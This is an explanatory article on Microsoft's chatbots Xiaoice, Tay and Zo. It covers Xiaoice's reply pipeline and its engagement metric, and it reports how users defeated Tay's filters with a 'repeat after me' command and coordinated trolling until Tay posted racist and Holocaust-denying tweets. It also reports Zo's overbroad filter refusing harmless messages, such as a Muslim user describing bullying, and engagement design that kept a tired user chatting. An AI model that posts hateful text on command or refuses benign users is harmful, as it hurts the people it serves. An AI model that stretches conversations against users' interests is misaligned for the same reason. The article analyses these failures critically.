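# Microsoft's social chatbots Xiaoice and Zo, before and after Tay

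## From Xiaoice to Tay: why Microsoft expected an American version to work

Xiaoice is a chatbot that Microsoft launched in China on 29 May 2014 to hold open-ended conversations and keep people company. The name means "Little Ice". Microsoft later built versions for Japan, the United States, India and Indonesia, and in July 2020 it turned the Xiaoice business into a separate company. The first American version, Tay, ran on Twitter for about 16 hours in March 2016 before Microsoft withdrew it because it was posting racist and sexist messages. Zo, a more restricted successor, ran from December 2016 until 2019.

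Programs of this kind are called social chatbots. *From Eliza to XiaoIce* (2018), by Shum, He and Li, all at Microsoft, says that a social chatbot should be a companion with whom the user forms an emotional connection, and that it does not have to answer every question. The paper contrasts social chatbots with flight-booking systems and assistants such as Apple's Siri, which aim to complete a task and end the conversation as quickly as possible. A social chatbot can also report the weather or recommend a song, but it takes its time, offers opinions and brings up new topics. Microsoft therefore judged Xiaoice mainly by conversation-turns per session (CPS), the average number of exchanges in a session. Each version also had a persona, a fixed character with an age, a sex and a manner of speaking that its replies had to fit.

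By July 2018 the family had reached five countries and more than 40 platforms, according to *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018), the fullest account of the system by Microsoft's engineers. The table shows only the main platforms.

| Chatbot | Country | Launch | Main platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaoice | China | May 2014 | WeChat, QQ, Weibo, Meipai |
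| Rinna | Japan | Summer 2015 | LINE |
| Tay | United States | March 2016 | Twitter, GroupMe, Kik |
| Zo | United States | December 2016 | Facebook Messenger, among others |
| Ruuh | India | By August 2017 | Facebook Messenger |
| Indonesian version | Indonesia | By August 2017 | LINE |

### Xiaoice's reception in China

Within 72 hours of the launch, users had added Xiaoice to 1.5 million chat groups. That July the team released it on several large Chinese social networks, where it held more than 200,000 simultaneous conversations in the first 24 hours, according to Microsoft's *Meet XiaoIce, Cortana’s Little Sister* (2014). Zhou and colleagues report that sessions averaged 5 turns with the first generation of the software and 19 with the third, released in August 2015, compared with 1 to 3 for digital assistants. According to GeekWire, the New York Times reporter John Markoff told a conference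 in 2015 that a quarter of users had written "I love you" to the chatbot.

By March 2016 Microsoft was citing 40 million users for Xiaoice. Vanian (2016), in *How a Microsoft Research Project Captured the Hearts of Millions*, an article for Fortune, described the 40 million as Xiaoice's followers on the social network Weibo and wrote that 15 million of them chatted with it, but did not say over what period. Microsoft's later totals are similarly loose, since Zhou and colleagues count every subscribed user as "active". Even with 15 million users Xiaoice was very popular, but the 40 million were not all in regular conversation with it.

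Peter Lee, then Microsoft's head of research, said Xiaoice's success had led the company to ask whether an American version would be "just as captivating in a radically different cultural environment". The linguist Victor Mair noted in Language Log's *AI for youth* (2016) that Rinna had already met with widespread approval in Japan since its introduction the previous summer. So Microsoft had evidence from two countries that people liked these programs and kept talking to them. But its published measures, subscribers and turns per session (CPS), could not show how a chatbot would hold up against users who set out to make it misbehave, because a long session of abuse counts towards CPS just as a long friendly one does.

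### Tay's 16 hours

Microsoft released Tay on 23 March 2016 for Americans aged 18 to 24. On launch day the company disclosed little about the technology. It had built Tay from anonymised public data, machine learning and material written by a staff that included improvisational comedians, according to *Microsoft Unveils Sarcastic Millennial Chat Bot Powered By Artificial Intelligence* (Vanian, 2016). Tay would also record its conversations to adapt its language to each user. Its profile advertised this learning with the tagline "The more you talk the smarter Tay gets."

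Lee later wrote that Microsoft's team had built "a lot of filtering" into Tay, run extensive studies with diverse groups of users and stress-tested it under a variety of conditions. Tay also gave safe, canned replies on some topics, including Eric Garner, a Black man whom New York police killed in 2014.

Users then found two ways past these measures. The simpler one was a command. Walker (2016), in the magazine Reason, explained that anyone who wrote "repeat after me" could make Tay post whatever words came next, and that people from online message boards were soon feeding it the most offensive things they could think of. It is not publicly known whether Microsoft had programmed Tay to repeat users or Tay had picked this up. The other way was ordinary conversation, in which Tay composed hateful replies of its own, including a denial of the Holocaust in answer to a plain question. Blocking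 the command would therefore have stopped only the copied messages. Some bad replies also came without a determined attacker. A reporter for MIT Technology Review received a crude remark about sexual violence after doing little more than teasing Tay about its taste in music.

Microsoft took Tay offline after about 16 hours and more than 96,000 tweets. It blamed a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's "commenting skills".

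### Lee's apology

On 25 March, Lee published a fuller statement, Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). He apologised for the tweets and wrote that they reflected neither the company nor the way it had designed Tay. He attributed them to a coordinated attack by some people who exploited a vulnerability. He wrote that Microsoft had prepared for many types of abuse but had made a "critical oversight" for this specific attack, and that it took full responsibility for not foreseeing this possibility.

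Lee did not name the oversight, as Vanian (2016) observed the same day in *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*. Lee could have meant the repeat command, the learning process or a gap in the filters, and each would need a different fix. The computer ethicists Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017) point out in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming* that Lee's account also leaves open whether the developers knew of the vulnerability beforehand and how closely anyone watched Tay after release. They also find it unclear whether Microsoft withdrew Tay because of the tweets or because of the public outcry over them.

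Lee said Microsoft would bring Tay back only when it could better anticipate malicious intent, but he did not explain what would have to change. On 30 March, Microsoft accidentally put Tay back online during testing. The chatbot posted about smoking cannabis, then got stuck in a loop, sending its followers the same message several times a second. Microsoft shut it down again and never relaunched it, releasing Zo instead.

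The day before Lee's statement, Caroline Sinders, a researcher who designed and tested chatbot software, published *Microsoft's Tay is an Example of Bad Design* (Sinders, 2016). She argued that if users can teach a bot to be racist, the designers have made a design error and are responsible for it. Lee described one unforeseen attack on an otherwise prepared system, whereas Sinders thought hostile input was normal on Twitter and Microsoft should have designed for it from the start.

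### Why Tay failed where Xiaoice had not

Many early accounts blamed the failure on machine learning. Future of Life Institute's *Tay the Racist Chatbot* (2016) attributes it to the way Tay developed its conversation, by analysing and incorporating the tweets people sent to it. According to Sinders, if a large share of the messages is racist, they train the bot towards racist replies unless its designers have set limits against that. Miller and colleagues argue that all "learning software", which they define as any program that changes itself in response to its interactions, has this sort of vulnerability. Its developers cannot be confident how it will behave after release, and they may not be able to trace a fault to a particular part of a neural network.

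This explains how Tay could go wrong, but not why Xiaoice had not, because Xiaoice also learned from its users. Perhaps the two programs learned in different ways. In early 2016 Xiaoice relied mainly on retrieval, searching a store of existing sentences for a suitable answer. It is quite possible that the programs differed in how quickly new material reached their replies, or in who checked it first, but outsiders cannot test this because Microsoft published no comparable description of Tay.

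Peter Bright of Ars Technica suggested that Chinese censors and users' fear of losing their accounts "may well protect the bot", in a passage quoted in Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots*. Nobody could teach Xiaoice about the Tiananmen Square massacre, for example, because the messages would be deleted. (Xiaoice also came to have its own political filters.) Bright offered his explanation as an intuition and noted that Microsoft's researchers were probably still working on the question. In Fortune, Vanian made a similar argument about the data, saying that Xiaoice had learned its language from a heavily regulated web and Tay from Twitter, which was much less regulated.

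Microsoft's Japanese chatbot, Rinna, is a check on this theory because it ran in a country without China's system of internet censorship. Language Log does not record Rinna being corrupted as Tay was; Mair asks why Chinese and Japanese users had never thought much of messing around with their chatbots. Censorship may have helped Xiaoice, but a Microsoft chatbot could evidently do without it. This one comparison doesn't show much more than that, since Rinna also differed from Tay in its language, its users and its main platform, a messaging app.

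Another explanation centres on the platform. Harvard University's *TayTweets with Trolls* argues that by choosing a public medium, Microsoft exposed Tay's learning to the whims of Twitter's users. Miller and colleagues add that Twitter gave attackers a large audience. Anyone could see at once that a provocation had worked, and could copy it. Xiaoice complicates the contrast between public and private chat, because it operated on Weibo, a network much like Twitter, and in a great many group chats. A better test would be Tay's record on GroupMe and Kik, the two messaging services where it also ran. If the same program stayed civil there, the public setting would look decisive. Lee's apology dealt only with the tweets, so it doesn't show how Tay behaved on those services.

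Others emphasised the attackers' role. Vanian traced many of them to the message boards 4chan and 8chan, and the Santa Clara ethics blogger complained that much of the coverage ignored this. In the blogger's view, a group had deliberately polluted Tay in a short time, so the chatbot should not be treated as a reflection of online conversation in general. That is a fair correction, but it doesn't explain why no such group went after Xiaoice or Rinna. The effects of organised trolling and public posting are also very hard to separate on this evidence, because both were present on Twitter on the same day and each made the other more effective.

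The case for inadequate testing and filtering is stronger, because some of the evidence comes from Tay itself. Sinders noticed that Microsoft had written special responses for Eric Garner but not for subjects such as rape, domestic violence or Gamergate, an online harassment campaign against women in the video game industry. Tay gave safe answers about Garner but offensive ones about subjects Microsoft had not prepared for, to the same public on the same day. The comparison is imperfect because nobody knows whether attackers tried as hard to provoke Tay about Garner, but it shows that Microsoft had a working tool and applied it narrowly. The technology analyst Azeem Azhar also thought that Tay should have refused or deflected messages containing words such as "genocide". Broad word lists can cause problems of their own, as they later did in Zo.

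Azhar also denied that the attack was hard to foresee. In Business Insider's *Here's why Microsoft's teen chatbot turned into a genocidal racist*, he noted that internet users had been hijacking public votes and similar events for almost two decades, most recently the poll that chose "Boaty McBoatface" as the name for a British research ship. Miller and colleagues conclude that developers should begin with a controlled learning environment and volunteer users, submit such experiments to something like the review boards that oversee university research on people, and test for much longer before exposing the public. They also hold that human monitoring during the first 24 hours was the minimum professional standard and would have kept the public from seeing any of the offensive tweets.

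The vetting described in that last claim would have been very hard to do, because Tay was posting about 100 tweets a minute. Staff could have checked every one only by slowing the service drastically or releasing it to far fewer people. But a small release is close to what the three ethicists recommend, and it would probably have revealed the repeat command with little harm. The public record doesn't show whether Xiaoice went through harsher tests before its own launch. It may never have needed them. If Chinese users rarely attacked the chatbot, for whatever reason, two years of success in China would have given Microsoft very little practice in defending one.

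## How Xiaoice chooses a reply and keeps its persona

Microsoft published little about how Tay composed its replies, but it has described Xiaoice in detail. Zhou and colleagues document the July 2018 version in a paper they revised for journal publication in 2020. This version predates chatbots built on large language models, in which a single neural network writes every reply. It combined search engines, classifiers and hand-written rules with a neural network that wrote only some of its sentences.

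### One message, step by step

The paper's main example is a chat with a man who is nervous because his company wants him to be lead singer in a competition. Xiaoice encourages him, then mentions that its own idol, Ashin of the band Mayday, is a lead singer too. The man gets bored, Xiaoice recommends a good night's sleep, and he says he is going to bed. Xiaoice replies that it will see its idol in its dreams. The man keeps chatting, and in his eleventh message he says that Xiaoice must like Ashin a lot.

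The software first rewrites each message so that it makes sense on its own and contains enough information for the later searches. It identifies names, replaces pronouns with them and completes fragments, using a record of the session. When the man says he neither likes nor dislikes "him", the rewritten message names Ashin. When Xiaoice offers to send a song and he answers "Okay", the message becomes a request for *The Time Machine*.

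Classifiers then label the user's topic, intent, mood and opinion. For the remark about Ashin, they recorded a request about music and a mood that had changed from sad and nervous to neutral. The user's profile described him as a quiet, serious 25-year-old salesman who was interested in singing.

Next, the software sets the same kinds of labels for the reply. In this example, the reply had to stay on the topic, give information, sound happy and express a positive opinion. Simple rules derive some of these labels from the user's, and the rest come from Xiaoice's profile, which describes an affectionate 18-year-old woman who is fond of music, games and films. The paper represents the result as a state, s = (Qc, C, eQ, eR), where Qc is the rewritten message, C the conversation so far, eQ the labels for the user and eR the labels for the reply.

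A dialogue manager uses this state to pick a skill. Xiaoice had 230 skills, from weather reports to bedtime sheep-counting, besides its general conversation engine, Core Chat. A photograph triggers a skill for commenting on images, and some keywords trigger particular tasks. The chat about Ashin passed from general conversation to a music version of Core Chat, then to a skill that played the song and another that offered a reminder about concert tickets. When a message triggers several skills at once, the manager chooses based on its confidence in each, preset priorities and the context, and it avoids switching too often.

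Xiaoice uses another classifier to decide when to change the subject. Signs that it should include bland messages from the user ("OK", "go on") or a reply of its own that merely repeats what the user wrote. A ranking model then chooses a new topic that is related, fresh and popular, and that suits the user's interests. In a month-long A/B test comparing live users with and without the feature, topic management added half a turn to the average Core Chat session.

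### Three sources of replies

Most of Core Chat's replies come from a database of messages paired with the answers they received. Microsoft filled it with exchanges from social networks, forums and news comments, and after the launch it added Xiaoice's own conversations, which came to more than 30 billion pairs by May 2018. A search engine finds up to 400 pairs that suit the user's message and uses their answers as candidate replies. This method, called retrieval, works well on popular subjects but leaves gaps on new or rarely discussed ones.

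Neural generation fills some of those gaps. A recurrent neural network, which reads and writes a sentence one word at a time, composes up to 20 candidates. It receives the persona through a vector, v = σ(W_Q·eQ + W_R·eR), which combines the labels for the user with those for the reply. The network learns the matrices W_Q and W_R in training, and σ maps each number to the range 0 to 1. The network takes in v at every word, so each word it writes depends on who is speaking and to whom. In the paper's example, a network without a persona gives its age first as 16 and then as 18. Xiaoice says 18 both times and, when asked if it was also 18 last year, replies that it had wished to stay 18 forever.

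The remaining candidates are sentences from public lectures and news quotations that weren't originally replies. Searching for only the user's words would tend to return sentences that repeat them, so the software adds related terms from a knowledge graph, a map of subjects that people often mention together. For example, a question about Beijing also brings up sentences about the Great Wall and local snacks. These candidates are generally worse than the stored answers but cover far more topics. They are also longer and more informative than the neural network's candidates.

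### Choosing among the candidates

A ranking model scores every candidate on how well it fits the message, the whole conversation and the target labels. If the candidate comes from a stored pair, the model also scores how closely the stored message resembles the new one. Xiaoice then picks at random among the candidates that score above a threshold.

This model was trained on sample replies that people rated 0, 1 or 2. A 0 means the reply is cold or irrelevant and likely to end the conversation. A 1 means it is acceptable and likely to keep the conversation going, and a 2 means it is empathetic, fits the persona and is likely to drive the conversation forward. In one of the paper's examples, a user complains of stomach pain. A reply asking whether the user has been drinking hot water, a common home remedy in China, ranks below one inviting the user to chat with Xiaoice as a distraction.

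To test the combination, three judges rated replies from different versions of the system in several thousand dialogue sessions. The hybrid version they rated used stored pairs and neural generation, but not the lecture and news sentences.

| System | Rated 2 | Rated 1 | Rated 0 | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | 32.3% | 44.6% | 23.1% | 1.09 |
| Retrieval only | 22.1% | 42.9% | 35.0% | 0.87 |
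| Neural generation only | 6.1% | 27.3% | 66.6% | 0.40 |

The neural network did poorly on its own, with two-thirds of its replies rated 0. Adding it to retrieval still helped because the ranker could select its better replies and discard the rest, though nearly a quarter of the combined system's replies were also rated 0.

If no candidate is good enough, or the system fails or runs out of time, Xiaoice uses an editorial response, a line that staff wrote in advance. For example, Xiaoice might say that the question is difficult and ask what the user thinks. It also uses editorial responses to answer messages with improper content. Giving an editorial response is one of the triggers for changing the topic, so a user who raises something improper may get a deflection and then a new subject.

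### What reusing old conversations means for safety

According to Zhou and colleagues, Xiaoice was taking 70% of its replies from its own past conversations by 2018. Software labels each pair of message and reply before it enters the database, and keeps it only if the reply is empathetic and fits Xiaoice's persona. It also removes pairs that contain personal information, inappropriate content or spelling mistakes.

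This makes the system easier to control than one that writes every reply from scratch. Most of what Xiaoice says has already passed a filter, and engineers can delete a bad sentence from a database, which they cannot easily do with a trained neural network. The persona check also serves as a rough check for decency, because a rude answer doesn't suit a sympathetic character.

This protection depends on how well the filter works, though. Nobody could read 30 billion pairs, so most of the checking has to be automatic, and the paper gives no error rate for it. If the filter misses an offensive answer once, Xiaoice can retrieve it again for other users, and each new use could add another pair to the database. It is also unclear whether users' lines can become replies, or only Xiaoice's. If users' lines can, a patient group might still teach the bot something nasty that was too subtle for the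 filter to catch. A harmless sentence can also become cruel in a new context, and even "Yes" can give offence, according to the paper's discussion of ethics.

### How Microsoft arrived at an 18-year-old girl

Microsoft designs a different persona for each platform and region. For WeChat in China, the company collected the conversations of millions of users and labelled users "desired" if their messages contained no swearing, bullying or other inappropriate content. Most of the desired users were young women. Microsoft therefore made Xiaoice an 18-year-old girl who is reliable, sympathetic, affectionate, funny, and knowledgeable without showing off.

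The conclusion doesn't follow very well from the data. The paper doesn't compare the desired users with the whole user base, so young women may have been the majority of the desired users simply because many users overall were young women. And if Microsoft wanted a character who never swears or bullies, it could have copied their manner without their age and sex.

Microsoft may have done its analysis of desired users before the launch, but it may also have used it later to refine or justify a character it already had. The explanation about desired users is missing from the 2018 version of the paper and appears only in the revision. Nautilus' *Your Next New Best Friend Might Be a Robot* (2016) recounts an interview that a Chinese journalist conducted with Xiaoice in July 2014, two months after the launch, when it already had the persona of a 17-year-old girl. The journalist asked why it didn't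 get angry when so many people mocked and insulted it. So users in China did abuse the bot despite its pleasant persona, even if no campaign like the one against Tay followed.

Researchers have criticised female chatbot personas in general. *Exploring Gender Biases in Language Patterns of Human-Conversational Agent Conversations* (2024), a research proposal, says that designers mostly depict conversational agents as friendly, obedient and submissive women. *Bias and Fairness in Chatbots* (2023), an overview of the field, warns that when such a bot responds meekly to abuse, it makes the abuse look acceptable and reinforces the stereotype that women are accommodating. A journalist writing in The Next Web (2020) made a similar criticism of Xiaoice, citing a UNESCO study which found that female voices in digital assistants reinforce gender bias.

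*State-of-the-art in Open-domain Conversational AI* (2022), a survey that found more female than male personas among 100 systems, offers a partial reply. It cites research in which users often preferred agents that matched the stereotype for a task, and other work suggesting that human traits, including gender, build trust. It also raises the question of whether users' attitudes need to change more than the bots do. But evidence that people like a stereotype doesn't show whether using it every day strengthens it. That still needs testing, and *Exploring Gender Biases in Language Patterns of Human-Conversational Agent Conversations* calls for more empirical work on it.

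None of this research tested Xiaoice. Zhou and colleagues reproduce one long conversation as an example of winning a user's trust through humour. In it, the user calls Xiaoice stupid, shameless and a liar, and Xiaoice teases the user back without objecting to the insults or ending the chat.

Xiaoice is no longer offered only as a girl. Chen (2021) interviewed a 26-year-old woman whose Xiaoice companion was a virtual boyfriend. The labels, filters and rankings make replies in character more likely but cannot guarantee them. Shum and colleagues list inconsistent personality and responses in long dialogues as Xiaoice's main technical limitation.

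### Designing for longer conversations

Microsoft averages conversation-turns per session (CPS) over millions of users, typically for one to six months, and calls the result expected CPS.

Zhou and colleagues describe conversation as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of choices made one after another. At each turn, the program observes the current state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The reward comes from the user's responses, so the best strategy is the one that keeps people talking most over the long run. Xiaoice first chooses a skill, then a reply within that skill.

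In practice the model served mainly as a guide for the engineers, who wrote many of the rules for choosing skills by hand, tried changes on live users and watched the effect on CPS and user numbers. The paper acknowledges that nobody has yet shown the benefit of building the whole system around a single model. Some parts did learn directly from engagement. For example, the software automatically assigned ratings of 1 and 2 to comments on images, based on how often users had followed up on each comment.

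| Generation | Release | CPS | "Active" users | Some of the new features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2014 | 5 | 2.9 million | Text chat by retrieval |
| 2 | July 2014 | 7 | 5 million | More than one platform |
| 3 | August 2015 | 19 | 20 million | Images and voice |
| 4 | August 2016 | 23 | 150 million | Music and film chat |
| 5 | August 2017 | 23 | 500 million | Neural generation, phone calls |
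| 6 | July 2018 | 23 | 660 million | Empathy models, control of home devices |

CPS reached 23 before Microsoft introduced neural generation or the empathy models, and then stopped rising. Xiaoice's developers attribute this to the practical skills they were also adding, which shorten conversations by getting things done quickly. That is plausible, but the averages alone can't confirm it.

The user figures count subscribers, whether or not they still chat. The 2018 version of the paper called the 660 million simply "users", and in 2021 Chen still gave the number as "660 million users worldwide".

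Microsoft compares Xiaoice's 23 turns with 9 for conversations between people and 14.6 for Amazon's latest Alexa systems. The 9 comes from Microsoft's own user study, but the paper gives no details of the study alongside the figure. People often stop talking because they have settled what they wanted to discuss, so fewer turns don't mean that people are worse to talk to.

The 14.6 comes from the Alexa Prize, a competition to build chatbots for Alexa users. Microsoft's source, *Advancing the State of the Art in Open Domain Dialog Systems* (2018), also gives an average of 12.6 turns for all the competing bots by the end of the 2018 semifinals. Teams had added games and quizzes to get longer conversations and higher ratings. The organisers told them to remove these in 2017 and banned them in 2018. Xiaoice had tongue twisters and many other amusements, so the comparison is rather unequal.

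### Does CPS measure what Microsoft wants?

The empathy module is a good test of CPS because Microsoft considered it the most important feature of the sixth generation. In an A/B test on Weibo, the module made no significant difference to CPS, while the number of active users rose from 0.5 million to 5.1 million in three months. If the module caused that growth, CPS did not capture the benefit. But Zhou and colleagues don't say how many users a comparison group without the module gained over the same period. It is also unclear whom they counted. Fortune reported in 2016 that Xiaoice had 40 million Weibo followers, so either "active" meant something narrower than following the account, or the test covered only some users.

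*The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* acknowledges that a chatbot can inflate its conversation-turns per session (CPS) with tricks such as repeatedly asking what the user means. It argues that averaging over months removes the benefit of many such tricks, because few people return to a bot that bores them. This is only partly convincing. People who give up on Xiaoice contribute no more sessions, so the average increasingly reflects those who stayed, and it could even rise as others leave. Counting the people who still chat would reveal the loss, but counting subscribers might not.

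A bigger problem is that a long conversation isn't necessarily good for the user. In the Ashin chat, which the paper cites as an example of topic management, Xiaoice introduced the song when the man was bored and about to leave for bed. He thanked it for the song, but a tired person who should have gone to sleep would have added just as much to CPS by staying to chat. Averaging over six months wouldn't separate the two cases, because people also return to habits they would rather break.

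### Outside evaluations

All of these results are Microsoft's own. Rival companies have also tested Xiaoice, and they rated its conversation much lower.

*Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) introduced Google's chatbot Meena and compared it with Xiaoice. Twenty-nine Mandarin-speaking volunteers held 119 conversations with Xiaoice, and five crowd workers judged each of 1,173 replies on whether it made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. They rated 45% of the replies sensible and 17% specific, an average of 31%. Meena scored 79% on the same measure and people scored 86%. A dummy program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok" scored 35%, though in a different test with fixed prompts.

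The comparison disadvantaged Xiaoice in several ways. Most volunteers shared one Weibo account, which confused the profile Xiaoice builds of each user, and they had no clear way to reset it between conversations. Microsoft's team also told Google that Weibo had recently been running a limited version with the smallest index of stored replies. Adiwardana and colleagues concede that the measure arguably favours Meena, because Microsoft designed Xiaoice for long-term engagement. A second group of judges gave Xiaoice 36% on a sample of the same chats, so the choice of judges doesn't seem to explain the low score.

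*PLATO-2* (Bao, He and colleagues, 2020), a paper from the Chinese company Baidu, compared Xiaoice on Weibo with Baidu's own Chinese model. Crowd workers scored both from 0 to 2.

| Measure | Xiaoice | PLATO-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.869 | 1.737 |
| Informativeness | 0.822 | 1.683 |
| Engagingness | 0.560 | 1.600 |
| Humanness | 0.260 | 1.480 |

Engagingness is the most telling of these for Xiaoice because it measures whether the judge would like to talk to the bot for a long time. Xiaoice did use a more varied vocabulary than its rival. A year later, for *PLATO-XL*, Bao, He and colleagues (2021) had in-house staff chat with Xiaoice and three other commercial bots on 20 topics, for 7 to 14 rounds each. Baidu's newer model beat all four on every human rating.

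Both companies were promoting their own systems, and at least two of the three tests used the Weibo service, perhaps in its reduced form. Still, the newer neural models beat Xiaoice by a wide margin in all three, which shows that they gave better replies to strangers in short chats. The tests didn't measure how Xiaoice's regular users felt about it after months of conversation. Google's volunteers noticed empathy and a fun personality in Xiaoice even when its replies had little to do with what they had said, which may help explain how it kept people talking for 23 turns despite such low scores.

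## How Microsoft restricted Zo's topics, and how the restrictions failed

Zo was Microsoft's second attempt at a social chatbot in the United States. Microsoft said in December 2016 that it had built Zo on the same technology as Xiaoice and Rinna, which had worked in Asia. It also changed two things that had hurt Tay: where people could talk to the chatbot and what the chatbot would talk about.

### A quieter launch

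Zo appeared in early December 2016 on Kik, a private messaging app, where early users had to request an invitation. According to ITPro's *Microsoft reveals Zo chatbot as follow-up to Tay*, Microsoft limited sign-ups to people with Kik accounts to prevent abuse. That can't have been much of an obstacle, since anyone could open an account.

Leaving out Twitter probably mattered more, since only one person sees a provocation in a private chat. Microsoft's executives explained the choice differently, telling PYMNTS that a one-on-one setting would help Zo build a stronger connection with its users.

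Reports from that month disagree about whether Zo was available on Twitter. PYMNTS wrote that users couldn't reach Zo there, while MSPoweruser's *Microsoft's Zo chatbot launches on Facebook, Twitter and Snapchat* described an invitation-only preview. Wired UK's *Microsoft chatbot Zo is a censored version of Tay* (2016) reported that the sign-up form asked for a Twitter handle, which may have caused the confusion.

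By September 2017 Zo was on Facebook Messenger, Kik and GroupMe. Chloe Rose Stuart-Ulin's Quartz article *Microsoft’s politically correct chatbot is even worse than its racist one* reported that it was also on Skype and Twitter by July 2018. Tay had failed on Twitter, but Zo caused no comparable scandal there, which is weak evidence against blaming the platform alone. However, Microsoft told BuzzFeed News in July 2017 that it had seen no coordinated attempt to corrupt Zo, so the new defences may never have faced the kind of attack that brought down Tay.

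Zo's persona was a teenage girl, and its website showed a girl who looked about 14. Zo greeted a writer for Kotaku Australia with "Yay! A new friend!" and joked that a privacy statement should come standard with any friendship. It played games, sent GIFs, gushed about celebrities and acted resentful about maths problems.

By mid-December 2016, Zo had chatted with more than 100,000 people in the United States, and over 5,000 of them had held a conversation lasting more than an hour. The longest conversation ran to 1,229 turns over 9 hours and 53 minutes. Microsoft reported these figures as a success, but some users who talked to Zo for that long might also come to confide in it.

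### How Zo deflected politics

Bloomberg's *Microsoft's New Chatbot Zo Won't Talk Politics or Racism* describes a short test of Zo in the month it launched. When Bloomberg asked whether President-elect Donald Trump was racist, Zo replied "that kinda language is just not a good look" and added an "OK" emoji. When asked whether Hillary Clinton was a crook, it said that "politics is something you're not supposed to casually discuss". It also wouldn't talk about Brexit or Black Lives Matter. After these four refusals, Bloomberg asked what Zo did want to talk about, and it suggested discussing who invented the first pickle.

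Bloomberg also sent Zo a moving image of Hitler. Zo replied that it couldn't read that type of file yet, and it avoided trouble only because of this technical limitation.

At least one of Zo's deflections was almost certainly a stock reply, which Xiaoice's engineers would call an editorial response. *Microsoft Debuts Another Wise-Cracking Chatbot* (Vanian, 2016) quotes Zo's answer to a question about Trump: "People can say some awful things when talking politics so I don't discuss." Seven months later, the BuzzFeed News reporter typed only "Sarah palin" and got the same sentence, which Neowin's *Shades of Tay* reproduces.

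Microsoft disclosed little about how Zo decided when to use such a line. A spokesperson told Quartz that Zo ran on neural networks, including long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which carry information forward from earlier words as they process a text. To reduce bias, the company combined "machine learning, semantic models, rules and real-time human injection". The last phrase suggests that staff could step in while Zo was running, but it isn't clear whether they wrote replies, blocked subjects or only adjusted the rules. The team also reviewed users' concerns.

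Zo shared Xiaoice's underlying technology, so it may well have detected improper messages and substituted prepared replies in a similar way. This is an inference, since Microsoft doesn't mention a shared filter in its statements. The two chatbots' barred subjects must have differed at least in part, because Zo's included American politicians.

### Harmless messages that Zo refused

Stuart-Ulin chatted with Zo on and off for more than a year. In her most informative test, she wrote "I get bullied sometimes", and Zo sympathised and asked what had happened. When she wrote "I get bullied sometimes for being Muslim", it answered "so i really have no interest in chatting about religion", or told her to stop talking about politics. The word "Muslim" is the obvious trigger for these refusals.

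She also told Zo that a song it had just sent her "played at my bar mitzvah", and Zo dismissed her condescendingly. When she wrote "We have church on Sunday", Zo replied only with a casual remark about having to go to work afterwards. This is a weaker test because the two messages differ in more than the religion they mention. Still, the replies suggest that a rule against discussing religion restricted Jewish and Muslim users more than Christians.

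A word filter would behave this way. It compares each message with a list of words and blocks any message that contains one, whatever the rest of the message means. Adding more text would not unblock the message, and Quartz found that Zo reacted to flagged terms however much other text surrounded them. A person reading the message about bullying would see "for being Muslim" as a reason for more sympathy, but a word filter would block the message because it contains "Muslim."

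Whether Zo used a literal list is less certain. A classifier trained on abusive messages can also learn to treat the word "Muslim" as a sign of abuse, regardless of context. "Bar mitzvah" would be an odd entry in a list of offensive terms, and Microsoft declined to explain why Zo reacted to it.

Nearly all the blocked religions, places and people matched subjects that trolls had used against Tay, according to Quartz. That would explain why Zo's filter did not block mentions of church. Microsoft seems to have prepared for a repeat of the attack on Tay, and some of the people harmed by the restrictions belonged to the groups that Tay had insulted.

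If a user kept raising a barred subject, Zo would eventually end the conversation, in one case with "like im better than u bye." This is a sensible way to treat someone who is trying to provoke a chatbot, but a filter that recognises only barred words can't distinguish that person from a teenager trying again to explain why her classmates bully her.

Zo's rudeness was a separate choice from the topic filter, which only had to keep the chatbot off a subject. Microsoft could have paired the same filter with a kind reply that acknowledged the bullying. The sarcastic teenage persona made each mistake more hurtful.

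Stuart-Ulin's headline calls Zo "even worse" than Tay, which is hard to accept when Tay had publicly denied the Holocaust. Her article also doesn't report how often each message failed. But the bullying example matters even without a count, because a chatbot that Microsoft presented as a teenager's friend had turned on a user for saying who she was.

### Offensive replies that got through

The same restrictions also let through remarks they should have blocked. In July 2017, the BuzzFeed News reporter followed the message about Sarah Palin with "What do you think about healthcare?" Zo replied, in its fourth message, "The far majority practise it peacefully but the quaran is very violent." When the reporter sent only Osama bin Laden's name, Zo said that his capture had followed years of intelligence gathering under more than one administration.

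A longer list would have caught bin Laden's name, which was as clear a signal as Palin's. The healthcare question is a harder case. Microsoft could have barred healthcare as another political subject, but nothing in the question hints at religion.

A filter on incoming messages decides only whether the system may answer normally. Once a message passes, the software finds or composes a reply using things people once wrote about all sorts of subjects. Microsoft told BuzzFeed News that it had drawn Zo's personality from publicly available conversations and some private chats. The healthcare reply reads like half of an argument about Islam, because its "it" refers to nothing the reporter had said. Zo may have retrieved the sentence whole, or its neural network may have assembled it. Either way, the problem arose after the user's message had passed the filter.

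Microsoft's *Design your bot so that it respects relevant cultural norms*, training material for developers, recommends filtering both the user's messages and the bot's. But word matching has the same weakness when applied to replies. Zo had misspelled "Quran" as "quaran", so a filter looking for the exact word would have missed the sentence.

Schlesinger, O'Hara and Taylor (2018), in *Let's Talk About Race*, describe a reply from Zo that no sensible word list would have stopped. In September 2017 they told Zo about A Tribe Called Red, a Canadian group that mixes hip-hop with First Nations music, and asked it to look the group up. Zo brought the subject up again a few turns later, which impressed them. When they asked, with a typo, what it thought, Zo replied only "Choctaw".

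The group's members descend from Cayuga and Ojibway peoples, whereas the Choctaw come from what is now the southeastern United States. Schlesinger and colleagues suspect that the software had associated the conversation with indigenous nations and produced the name of one. They call the reply racist because it treats thousands of distinct nations as interchangeable. Blocking the word "Choctaw" would have prevented the reply, but it would also have stopped Zo from ever naming the Choctaw.

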